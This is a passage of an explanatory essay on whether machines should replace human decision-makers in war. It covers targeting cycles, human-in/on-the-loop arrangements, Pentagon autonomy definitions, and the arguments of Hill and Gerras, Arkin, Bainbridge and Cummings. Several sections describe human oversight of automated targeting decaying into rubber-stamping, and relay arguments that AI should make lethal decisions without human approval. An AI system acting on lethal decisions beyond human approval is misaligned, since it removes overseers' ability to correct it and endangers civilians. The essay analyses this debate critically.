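# Can machines replace human decision-makers in war? The case for full automation and the case for keeping humans in the loop

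## How decisions to use force are made, and what part machines take

Automating military decisions means giving machines choices that soldiers, staffs and commanders used to make, such as which blip on a radar screen is an enemy, which target to attack first, when to fire and how to run a campaign. The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). In 1980 the US Navy first installed a gun that can find and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, and software that helps decision-makers compare options goes back to the 1970s. Newer software can take on many more of these tasks, and officers, engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a person must remain part of the process and, if so, at which point.

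Their answers depend a good deal on which decision they have in mind. It is easiest to start with a small one.

### One unknown aircraft

Suppose a crew is guarding an airbase with a radar and surface-to-air missiles, and an unidentified aircraft appears at the edge of the radar's range. Armed forces call what follows a targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. The last public edition of the US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The US Air Force's *Counterair* doctrine applies much the same sequence to air defence. For the crew at the airbase, it runs roughly like this.

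1. *Find.* The radar picks up a return and the computer opens a track on it. At this stage the aircraft is only an "emerging target", a term that commits nobody to anything: the crew can keep watching it, discard it, or put it on a list of things not to strike. Machines do nearly all of the detecting. A person may decide whether the object deserves attention.
2. *Fix.* Now the crew needs to know exactly where the aircraft is, and what it is. Software merges data from several sensors and can attach a label to the track, which the crew can check by, say, calling the pilot on the radio. The U.S. Air Force urges "great caution" with autonomous identification, because the aircraft may be a friendly one. This step also yields an estimate of how much time there is.
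3. *Track.* Sensors follow the aircraft until the episode is over. This is almost entirely machine work. If the radar loses the aircraft, the crew probably has to fix its position again, and perhaps find it again first.
4. *Target.* Here someone, or something, decides to attack. Staff check that the aircraft is a lawful target, that the rules of engagement (standing orders on when to use force) allow the shot, and that it serves the commander's aims. They estimate the harm to bystanders, choose a weapon and obtain approval. All this can take a long time. A computer can rank the threats, work out which launcher has the best shot and recommend it. Whether it may also give the approval is what most of the dispute is about.
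5. *Engage.* The order goes to the launcher and the missile flies. A person can press the button, or the computer can send the order itself. Identification continues throughout, since late news (the aircraft turns out to be an airliner) may change the decision.
6. *Assess.* Sensors show whether the missile hit. After a confirmed miss a second shot may follow, on a person's order or the machine's.

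The Department of Defense notes that when the system that detects a target can also attack it, the steps of finding and fixing the target may happen almost at once, and the approval process may become much shorter.

Military writers often summarise this sequence as US Air Force colonel John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. The crew observes the aircraft, orients itself by working out what the aircraft is and what it might do, decides, acts, and then observes the result. Finding, fixing and tracking belong to the first two stages, and the approval in step 4 is the "decide" stage. Much therefore happens before anyone makes a decision. By the time an officer at the airbase considers whether to fire, a computer may have located the aircraft, labelled it hostile and placed it at the top of a list, and the officer may have little else to go on. Ingvild Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction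 and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues on these grounds that a person added only at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for the human role comes from the same picture of a loop.

With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the specific action. The airbase computer displays the aircraft, its label and a recommended launcher, and waits. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The computer labels the aircraft, picks the launcher and fires unless the officer intervenes. Bode points out that the officer may have only a limited time to do so. With a human out of the loop, the crew switches the system on and nobody approves or supervises its individual shots.

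These arrangements differ in what happens if the officer does nothing. If the officer is in the loop, the aircraft flies on, but if the officer is on the loop, the missile launches. Out of the loop, no officer is involved. Moving from "in" to "on" is therefore a bigger change than it sounds, because the missile will then launch even if the officer is too distracted, confused or overloaded to respond.

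People still design "out of the loop" weapons, choose where to send them and turn them on. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of such weapons as working "without any human input or interaction", which is too strong if taken literally.

### One weapon, several arrangements

These three are mostly ways of using hardware rather than kinds of hardware. A ship's close-in gun is a good example.

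Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that US warships carry to stop missiles that have got past their other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun does its own searching, detecting, evaluating, tracking, engaging and "kill assessment", which is the entire targeting cycle. Against a missile it fires 4,500 rounds a minute, enough to empty its 1,550-round magazine in about twenty seconds. Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, explains that a crew has to activate an automatic mode, after which the gun can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. A human is on the loop only if an officer is watching the display and can halt the fire. Against small boats and helicopters, which a later version of the gun can also attack, a person stays in the loop. Because the gun is the same in every case, someone inspecting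 it in port could not tell which arrangement the crew would use at sea.

The Patriot missile system is similar. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with it in the late 1970s, writes in a report for the think tank CNAS (2017) that it has a semi-automatic mode, in which the computer helps but the operator remains in the loop, and an automatic mode that went well beyond earlier systems. Habits and training matter as well as switches. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the US Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of its Aegis combat system, concludes that organisations can put the same technology to work in very different ways. (Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.)

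Sometimes policy alone determines whether an operator is in the loop. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis of how the American terms fit current weapons, gives the example of the Altius, a drone built by the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril markets it as having an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final call on whether to attack, which puts that operator in the loop.

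Those terms differ from the loop vocabulary, and they matter because so much of the debate borrows them. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes these categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track candidates, rank the selected targets, time the shot and home in on the target. Many "fire and forget" missiles belong here.
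- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype of the autonomous kind, with a design that lets operators step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Just Security matches the semi-autonomous category to a human in the loop and the operator-supervised category to a human on the loop, though only roughly. For example, a "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. Suppose an operator approves an attack on one formation, and the tanks scatter to find cover during the twenty minutes a swarm of drones takes to arrive. The directive leaves unclear whether the operator has selected those targets if the drones then look for them one by one.

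The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous even if a supervising officer can stop it, whereas Bode uses the label for systems that work without human involvement or oversight. Phalanx in automatic mode, with an officer watching, is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition but not by Bode's, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a navy "has autonomous weapons". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the Pentagon's 2023 directive kept the 2012 definition, except that it dropped the word "human" before "operator" while defining an operator as a person. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

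### Weapons, decision support and the rest of "military AI"

Much of the software that armies are now buying is for decision support. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans, but it cannot fire a weapon and leaves the decision to a person. Bode separates three uses. Descriptive software gathers and presents data, predictive software looks for patterns and estimates what may come next, and prescriptive software recommends what to do. At the airbase, descriptive software would present a merged radar picture, predictive software would estimate that the aircraft will reach the runway in four minutes, and prescriptive software would recommend firing from the northern launcher.

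Real products can combine several of these functions. MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic sensors and social media posts, and uses image recognition to detect and track vehicles. Palantir says it also alerts users when conditions they have set are met and answers questions in plain English. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places such systems mainly in the observe and orient stages of Boyd's loop, but also partly in the "decide" stage, because the software can generate and rank options. At that stage, decision support begins to resemble an autonomous weapon. If an officer approves every recommendation within seconds, the two still differ formally because a person has to say yes, but there may be no difference in practice.

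Other software does neither job. An autopilot that keeps a drone on course does not select targets, and neither does a program that forecasts demand for spare parts or sorts personnel files. Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Machines are classified mainly by what they do, not by how sophisticated they are, so a crude device that attacks whatever emits a radar signal is an autonomous weapon and a very sophisticated navigation system is not.

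All of these systems are called "military AI". Wood and colleagues argue for dropping the label as far as possible, because an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. They seem to be right. People deferring too readily to recommendations is a serious worry with software that recommends targets, but not with a weapon that has no operator. The objection that nobody approved the attack applies to that weapon but not to the software, and neither objection applies to a system that manages spare parts.

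Official statements are similarly imprecise. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx has been able to do something very close to that for more than forty years. The official's statement can still be true if "AI" excludes older automation, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know whether American machines ever fire without a person's approval.

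### Three levels of decision

So far the decision has been whether to shoot at one aircraft. Planning an operation involves higher-level decisions about which targets to attack over the coming weeks, in what order, with which forces and to what end. A military staff normally prepares several alternatives, called courses of action, and a commander chooses among them. At a higher level still, political leaders in most states decide whether to start or escalate a war.

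Automation has gone furthest in decisions about individual engagements, mainly in defence against missiles and aircraft. Bode and Watts, in *Meaning-less human control*, cite an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems, and examine automation in 28 such systems. Some offensive weapons are automated too. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s. The evidence on more recent cases is less clear. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without operator control. Some analysts read a 2021 United Nations report as showing that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had done the same in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this.

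In planning, people make the decisions, but machines are giving them more advice. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would propose courses of action to commanders and could also "plan, test, and execute" multi-step actions. Just Security notes that it is unclear where this would fall in the Pentagon's categories, which were written for weapons. According to the Bloomberg report, an unpublished April 2026 revision of the targeting doctrine anticipates a shift from humans initiating actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and acknowledges that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

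No government has publicly claimed to have let a machine decide whether to go to war. However, decisions at one level can affect those at another. If the airbase computer shoots down a neighbouring state's aircraft by mistake, it may start a crisis that no leader chose. Software that shapes what a leader believes about an enemy can also influence the decision to go to war.

### Where the positions part

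Advocates of full automation hold that a machine should make and carry out any military decision it can handle better or faster than a person, without someone approving each one. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, makes a limited version of this case by citing ship self-defence systems as an example of a human in the loop making things work less well. Advocates of a division of labour hold that defence improves when tasks are assigned according to what people and machines each do well, with judgment and creativity left to people. A third group holds that law and morality require a person to make the decision to use force, however well a machine performs.

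The camps disagree on four questions: whether there is time for a person to decide, whether a machine can provide military judgment, whether a person and a machine together outperform the machine alone, and whether human supervisors catch the machine's errors. Evidence on these questions could resolve much of the disagreement between the first two camps. It is less directly relevant to the third, because some of its members would object to a machine that killed without a human decision even if it never made a mistake.

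## The case for letting machines decide

Most people who want to take the human out of the loop want to do so only in certain cases. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, argues for it in a narrow class of very fast decisions and says that neither full autonomy nor full human control is a "serious" answer. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, go much further, arguing in three essays for the college's journal *War Room* that machines should compete for any high-stakes decision in war. The two positions share several arguments, but some of these justify much less automation than others.

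### Competition

The competition argument starts from Boyd's loop. Software can cut the time a force needs to observe and orient almost to nothing, but as long as a person has to approve the action, the cycle goes no faster than that person. The Cipher Brief essay argues that if the enemy lets its machines decide, its cycle will run orders of magnitude faster, and the approval step may lose the fight. Hill and Gerras quote a remark Frank Kendall made as US Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall would let a person watch the machine, but he thought that a person who tried to intervene would lose too.

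The argument from speed depends on four conditions. The contest must be one that the faster side wins. The delay must come from human approval rather than from another step, such as moving the launcher. The machine's decisions must be good enough that a force doesn't lose through mistakes what it gains in speed. And the enemy must be willing to let its own machines act without human approval.

The best evidence in the Cipher Brief essay comes from cyber defence. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first observed attack on it. That average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. Software can now find a flaw and write the repair, but a person usually reviews the repair first, and a two-day review is often too late. This is a good case for automatic patching, where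 people can usually undo a bad repair. It is much weaker evidence about missiles, because the clock covers attacks by anybody on published flaws and cannot show that China or Russia has let machines approve lethal strikes. The essay also treats lethal force as the harder case.

Hill and Gerras add that "simple game theory" will push Russia and China to automate, for fear of falling behind the United States. They don't write the game down, but a simple version has two states, A and B, each of which either waits for human approval or automates. Using invented numbers, if one side is faster, it gains 3 points and the other loses 3. A state that automates also loses 1 point because its unsupervised system makes mistakes, such as shooting down friendly aircraft. A's result comes first in each cell.

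| | B waits for approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A waits for approval | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| A automates | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B waits, A gets 2 by automating and 0 by waiting. If B automates, A gets −1 by automating and −3 by waiting. A does better by automating in either case, and so does B, so both automate and end up with −1 when they could have had 0 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the game has this form whenever *c* is greater than zero and less than *g*, where *g* is the value of speed and *c* is the loss from mistakes.

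It is easy to change the assumptions so that the dilemma disappears or turns into something else:

- If mistakes cost more than speed is worth (*c* = 4, for example), each state does better by waiting whatever the other does, and there is no race.
- If the machine makes fewer costly mistakes than the person it replaces, *c* is negative. Both states automate and neither has anything to regret. Phalanx may be like this.
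- If two automated forces are likely to set each other off, the bottom-right cell is far worse than −1. Put it at −6, and a state whose rival has automated does better to wait and accept −3. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to automate first and make the other give way.
- If speed protects a state against a fast enemy but gains it little against a slow one, automating alone may not be worth the mistakes. Cut the faster side's gain from 3 to 0.5, and a state that automates alone gets −0.5 instead of 0. Each state will then wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

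Hill and Gerras say that Russia and China are motivated by fear of a disadvantage, which fits the assurance game as well as the prisoner's dilemma. The difference matters for policy because two states that believe each other's promises have no reason to break them in an assurance game, while in a prisoner's dilemma each would cheat if it could get away with it. Repeated dealings make restraint easier in both games, because cheating today can bring retaliation tomorrow. But someone has to detect the cheating, which is hard when the same hardware can operate with or without a human in the loop, as Phalanx can.

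Each kind of decision is also a separate game. A navy can automate its last-ditch defences and still let people choose bombing targets, so even a true prisoner's dilemma over missile defence would not force anyone to automate other decisions.

### Human failings

The second argument applies whatever the enemy does. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin starts from how badly soldiers behave. He expects that machines, though not perfectly ethical, could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result.

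Arkin gives several reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of its target, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. It feels no anger or desire for revenge. It could carry sensors that people lack, and combine information from many sources before it fires. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin says this probably played a part when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots fighting beside soldiers could also report crimes, which might deter some.

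To show how low the human standard is, Arkin uses an Army survey of American troops in Iraq in 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. These are some of the answers that Arkin reproduces:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
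| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 percent of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated noncombatants, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels, and losing a team member was also associated with more violations.

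These numbers are bad, but they mostly don't concern the decision an autonomous weapon would take over, which is whether to open fire. According to Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, "mistreating" meant stealing from noncombatants, damaging their property without need, or hitting or kicking them. Gale Pollock, then the acting Army surgeon general, replied at the time that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That may be fair about torture, where the survey asked for opinions, but it can't be right about mistreatment, which one in ten admitted.

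Arkin's (2015) evidence of human failure comes from a kind of war in which he wouldn't use the machines. The troops in the survey were fighting a counterinsurgency, but he would restrict autonomous weapons to wars between states because they would encounter fewer civilians there.

Arkin also thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war in combat, even after training. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives some reason to doubt this. In an American brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq, leaders used clips from war films in short discussions with their own subordinates. The researchers compared a random sample of 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with another of 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6 to 5.0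 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent. The share who reported hitting or kicking noncombatants also fell, from 6.1 to 3.3 percent, though chance could explain that drop.

The study had no randomised control group, and soldiers who had just heard what their leaders expected may have answered accordingly. But the later group had seen more of several kinds of combat, which should have made its answers worse. A session of 60 to 90 minutes seems to have helped a fair amount, though the problem Arkin describes remained, since about four in ten soldiers would not say afterwards that they would report mistreatment.

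Noel Sharkey (2012) objects in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that robots lack the sensors to tell civilians from fighters, a definition of "civilian" precise enough to program, and the common sense to fill the gaps. He also distinguishes an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy one is choosing the least harmful weapon, and software can already pick the bomb that would kill fifty children at a nearby school instead of two hundred. The hard one is deciding whether what the attack would gain justifies bombing at all, which he thinks only an accountable commander should do. Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", a program meant to block unlawful attacks, would depend entirely on information from recognition systems that nobody had yet built.

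Machine vision has improved a lot since 2012, so Sharkey's doubts about sensors have probably held up less well than his point about proportionality. He also objects to calling robots "humane", since only people can be humane. He is right about the word, but Arkin can still claim without it that commanders who used such weapons might kill fewer civilians.

A more serious gap seems to be that many atrocities don't begin with a frightened or furious soldier. Arkin's own list of causes includes pressure from above for a high body count, and his list of reasons for killing civilians includes terrorising a population and gaining a strategic advantage. A machine without feelings will carry out such a policy as steadily as any other, unless its makers let it refuse orders. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* lists the military's likely reluctance to grant that right among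 the objections Arkin thinks he can answer.

Arkin proposes much less than his reputation suggests. He wants machines to work alongside soldiers, with a human override, on narrow tasks such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter like the one in Korea's demilitarised zone. He also supports a moratorium until research shows whether the machines would save lives. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, an opponent of autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted, although he still objects to such targeting.

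### Lives and manpower

Armed forces have simpler reasons to want these weapons. Arkin lists the benefits that militaries claim, including fewer casualties on their own side and "force multiplication", which means getting more fighting power from the same number of people.

Protecting one's own troops is mainly an argument for unmanned weapons rather than for letting machines decide. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is already out of danger while deciding whether to fire. Giving that decision to a machine saves no more lives on the pilot's side unless waiting for a human to decide gets people killed.

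The shortage of operators is a better reason. Suppose a unit has 400 drones and 20 operators. If each drone needs a full-time pilot, 380 of them stay on the ground. But software can do most of the piloting while people still decide whether to attack. If the drones fly and search by themselves and call an operator only when they find something, and each decision takes a minute, the 20 operators can make 1,200 decisions an hour, or three per drone. The shortage is a reason to automate the decision itself only when targets come in bursts, a proper check takes much longer than a minute, or jamming cuts the link.

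Hill and Gerras think that manpower matters most to the rivals of the United States. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations. Their rulers also have reason to fear their own armies, and machines would make them less dependent on soldiers who might turn against them. If so, the payoff table is different for these states. A government that values automation for its own sake will automate whatever the other side does, and may not prefer a world in which both hold back. Hill and Gerras therefore expect arms control to fail to prevent such systems, although they think it could still limit a dangerous race. Everyone else has good reason to worry about autocrats depending less on soldiers, because soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd have sometimes been the last check on a ruler.

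Critics answer that a war is easier to start when it puts few of one's own troops at risk. Sharkey warns of rich countries fighting without risk to their own forces, and his *Killing Made Easy* (2012) places robots at the end of a long line of weapons, beginning with the thrown stone, that made killing easier by increasing the distance between attacker and target. This objection also applies to any unmanned weapon, whether a person or a machine decides to fire it. Ferguson, writing in the military journal *PRISM* in 2019, complains that a report for the US Congress dwelt on the hope that AI would lower casualties and protect troops, but included almost nothing about what might happen if ground units received it too early.

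### The chocolate factory

The arguments so far are that approval is slow or that people are bad at it. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, the second essay of their 2024 series, Hill and Gerras argue that under pressure approval will become a formality. The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt, fall behind, and start eating the chocolates and stuffing them into their clothes. The supervisor comes back, sees that no unwrapped chocolates got through, and calls for the belt to go faster.

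The target is a model that they call "humans with AI" and regard as official American doctrine. They reduce it to four steps:

1. People have valuable decision-making abilities that machines cannot and will not replicate.
2. Machines have valuable decision-making abilities that people cannot and will not replicate.
3. The combined abilities of people and machines exceed those of either alone.
4. Therefore people and machines working together will outperform either alone.

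They accept the first three for the sake of argument but deny that the fourth follows, because putting a person into a machine-speed system may damage the system. This reasoning is valid, since a team can have more abilities than its members and still do worse if they get in each other's way. Finding out how often that happens takes experiments on human-machine teams.

Hill and Gerras predict that in war, more sensors, masses of unmanned weapons and denser networks will demand faster and more complicated decisions, and the people making them will have less control over when they decide. A bottleneck will form, and each late decision will rest on older information, which makes the next ones worse. The people at the bottleneck can ask for help, but everyone else will be busy too. They can give up, but military culture forbids it. Or they can improvise, and Hill and Gerras describe three ways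 they might.

An officer may bundle decisions, approving a package of forty strikes instead of looking at each one. The officer is then effectively on the loop, though still described as in it. An officer may also defer to the machine. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, a system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each target and described having "zero added value as a human". Or officers may change the settings without permission, by giving decisions a lower priority, extending deadlines, asking for summaries instead of detail, or letting the machine handle more cases without asking. In a tightly connected system, each of these shortcuts can cause trouble far from the officer who took it.

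The Cipher Brief reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that human review loses much of its purpose unless the reviewer repeats all of the machine's work, which defeats much of the purpose of having the machine. The essay's example is Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who formally implemented changes to Pentagon cloud systems on behalf of more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding the changes. This overstates the dilemma somewhat, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A person can see that what the machine labeled a "missile launcher" is a school bus without studying all the data behind the label, and the essay acknowledges that catching such errors is valuable.

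As an account of how oversight decays, all this is persuasive. As an argument for full automation it has two holes.

According to reporting described in a Cipher Brief essay, Lavender's operators were under extreme pressure to strike at a high pace. That pressure came from their own organisation, not from an enemy whose machines were outpacing them, so commanders can relieve it by asking for fewer targets. An enemy does sometimes set the pace, as when missiles are coming at a ship, but Lavender is not evidence of that. The essay offers two options. One is to slow the system or narrow its task until review is real. The other is to admit that the decision is automatic and design the safeguards accordingly.

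The argument also depends on the quality of the machine. If the officer adds nothing, removing the officer leaves the same errors and makes them happen sooner. Hill and Gerras warn that operators who let the machine handle more cases may give it decisions it is "not fully equipped to manage". It would be no better equipped if a designer had given it the same decisions in advance. Hill and Gerras propose building and testing machines to make decisions, not just to advise. They suggest that a machine designed to weigh the risk to people might choose more compassionately than a person advised by a machine. They cite research in which decision-makers saw job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. People choosing targets from a machine's list might also see those targets as less human, but hiring is very different from combat.

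Hill and Gerras also describe the doctrine they are attacking as stricter than it is. They quote Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, saying in 2023 that a human is always "responsible for the use of force", and treat this as a promise to keep a human in the loop. But a commander can be responsible for a weapon without approving each shot, and the Pentagon's directive has a category for autonomous weapons.

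### From firing to commanding

Hill and Gerras ultimately want "empowered military AI", which War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, the first essay in their series, defines as AI that makes lethal or other high-stakes decisions under great uncertainty. That covers far more than shooting down missiles. They argue that the brain is a physical object, "made of meat", with no advantage that sufficiently advanced technology couldn't match. They call human superiority a theory to be tested, and propose simulated battles against human experts in which machines would have to be "better than the best".

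This is a reasonable way to find out, but Hill and Gerras don't apply it to both sides. In the last essay, they tell planners to assume that machines will inevitably surpass people in wartime decisions, and they would accept that the machines had failed only after perhaps decades of work and hundreds of billions of dollars.

Several of these arguments are weaker for decisions made at headquarters than for firing weapons. Waiting a minute for human approval matters much less when a plan takes two days to prepare than when a missile is incoming. Staff officers get tired and stubborn, but they seldom act out of rage at seeing a friend killed beside them. An army may run short of drone operators, but it needs few generals. The argument that humans are a bottleneck holds up best, because software can produce more plans than a staff can read, though the staff can usually ask for fewer. Advocates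 of automated command therefore have to show that the machine would choose better than the commander. Hill and Gerras write that "we have, in fact, barely begun" the research that could show this.

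## The case for dividing the work by what people and machines do well

Supporters of a division of labour think designers will build better defences by understanding what people and machines can each do than by trying to copy human decisions and creativity in software. They therefore think engineers would have the wrong goal under the test Hill and Gerras propose, which gives a machine a commander's job to see which of the two does it better.

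Phalanx in automatic mode fits this idea well. The gun measures a missile's path and corrects its own aim far faster than a human gunner could, and the crew decides when to switch it on. Supporters of this position therefore accept a good deal of automation, including some lethal automation. They object to giving either machines or people the tasks that each does badly.

Some senior officers take a similar view. In a foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (2025), edited by Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, General James Rainey of US Army Futures Command writes that the aim is to "offload risk and work to machines" so that soldiers are free to exercise judgment, practise the art of command and decide when to use lethal force.

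### From a list to a scale

The idea is much older than modern AI. The American psychologist Paul Fitts (1951), in *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, looked with nine co-authors for a general way to divide the work of air traffic control between people and machines. They came up with 11 comparisons, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce in full. In slightly plainer words, they are:

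| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
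| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. His report also mentions cost, training and the upkeep of skills as reasons that might change which tasks to automate. Taken literally, the list implies a simpler rule, that designers should automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people.

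Many engineers used the list less carefully, as if they could move tasks between people and machines without changing anything else. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who worked on industrial control rooms, explained why this goes wrong in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they still leave the operator an arbitrary set of tasks that they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

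An officer at the airbase who once identified thirty aircraft a day might now identify only those the computer can't. These will tend to be the hardest cases, and the officer will have had little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. She also saw a problem with having people check the computer's decisions. If a designer gave a decision to the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is hard to see how a human can tell whether the computer got it right.

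Bainbridge pointed out that automating one task changes how well people can do the others. De Winter and Dodou note that Fitts's report had already raised several of these issues, so her correction perhaps applies more to the engineers who used his list than to Fitts himself.

She suggested better displays and training, but offered no general scheme for deciding how much to automate. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed one in "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (2000). They divided a job into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it) and let the designer set the amount of automation separately for each. For the choosing stage they used a ten-level scale, which Sheridan had helped to develop in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level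 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

The difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is roughly the step from level 5 to level 6. The scheme also covers the stages before and after the decision to fire. The airbase could automate detection and tracking almost completely, keep the decision to fire at level 5, and let the missile guide itself once an officer has approved the shot. Parasuraman and his colleagues told designers to check how each setting affected the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, which answers Bainbridge's complaint fairly directly. Designers were then to consider how reliable the automation was and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision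 would be.

This replaced an all-or-nothing choice with a set of adjustable ones, but it also made the answer less general. De Winter and Dodou argue that the more detailed schemes that followed Fitts tend to apply only to particular settings, and that researchers have tried many of them only in laboratories. That may be why engineers kept going back to Fitts's crude list of 11 items.

### Why uncertainty matters

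None of these schemes does much to explain why "judgment" should be hard to automate. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, tried to explain it in her 2017 paper for the think tank Chatham House, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*. The paper ranks four kinds of behaviour, the lower three of which come from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen.

Skill-based behaviour is the practised, nearly automatic response to what a person sees and feels, such as holding an aircraft level. Rule-based behaviour means recognising a situation and following the procedure for it, as a pilot does with the checklist for an engine fire. When no procedure fits, people use knowledge-based behaviour, which is reasoning from their understanding of how things work. Expertise is the top level, and it lets someone with long experience make a good decision quickly when much is unknown.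 One of Cummings's examples is Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who lost both engines over New York in 2009. He had to judge within a few minutes whether he could reach a runway, and chose to land on the Hudson River.

Cummings holds that uncertainty grows as tasks move up the ladder, and that automation becomes less suitable as uncertainty grows. An autopilot can measure how far the aircraft has drifted and correct it, so it needs little beyond good sensors. A rule-following machine also needs good rules and has to recognise which one applies. Near the top, nobody can list the possible situations in advance, and software that learns from past examples may have none that resembles the present situation. At that level, she would use machines mainly to organise and filter information for a person.

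The airbase crew could face all four kinds of task in one afternoon. Keeping a missile on course is skill-based. Warning off an aircraft that crosses a marked line is rule-based. An aircraft that answers the radio politely but flies the wrong way requires knowledge-based reasoning, because the pilot could be lost, have a broken compass or be attempting a trick. Judging whether the whole raid is a feint to make the base use up its missiles takes expertise from the commander.

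Cummings's ladder improves on Fitts because it doesn't treat "judgment" as one ability that people have and machines lack. The same officer's decision can be easy to automate on a quiet sea and very hard to automate over a city. But the ladder describes a tendency rather than a fixed limit on automation. Systems handle unfamiliar problems far better now than they did in 2017, when she wrote, so the sensible place to stop automating has probably moved up the ladder.

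### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

The most developed version of the argument comes from economics. In *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022), economist Avi Goldfarb and international security scholar Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war.

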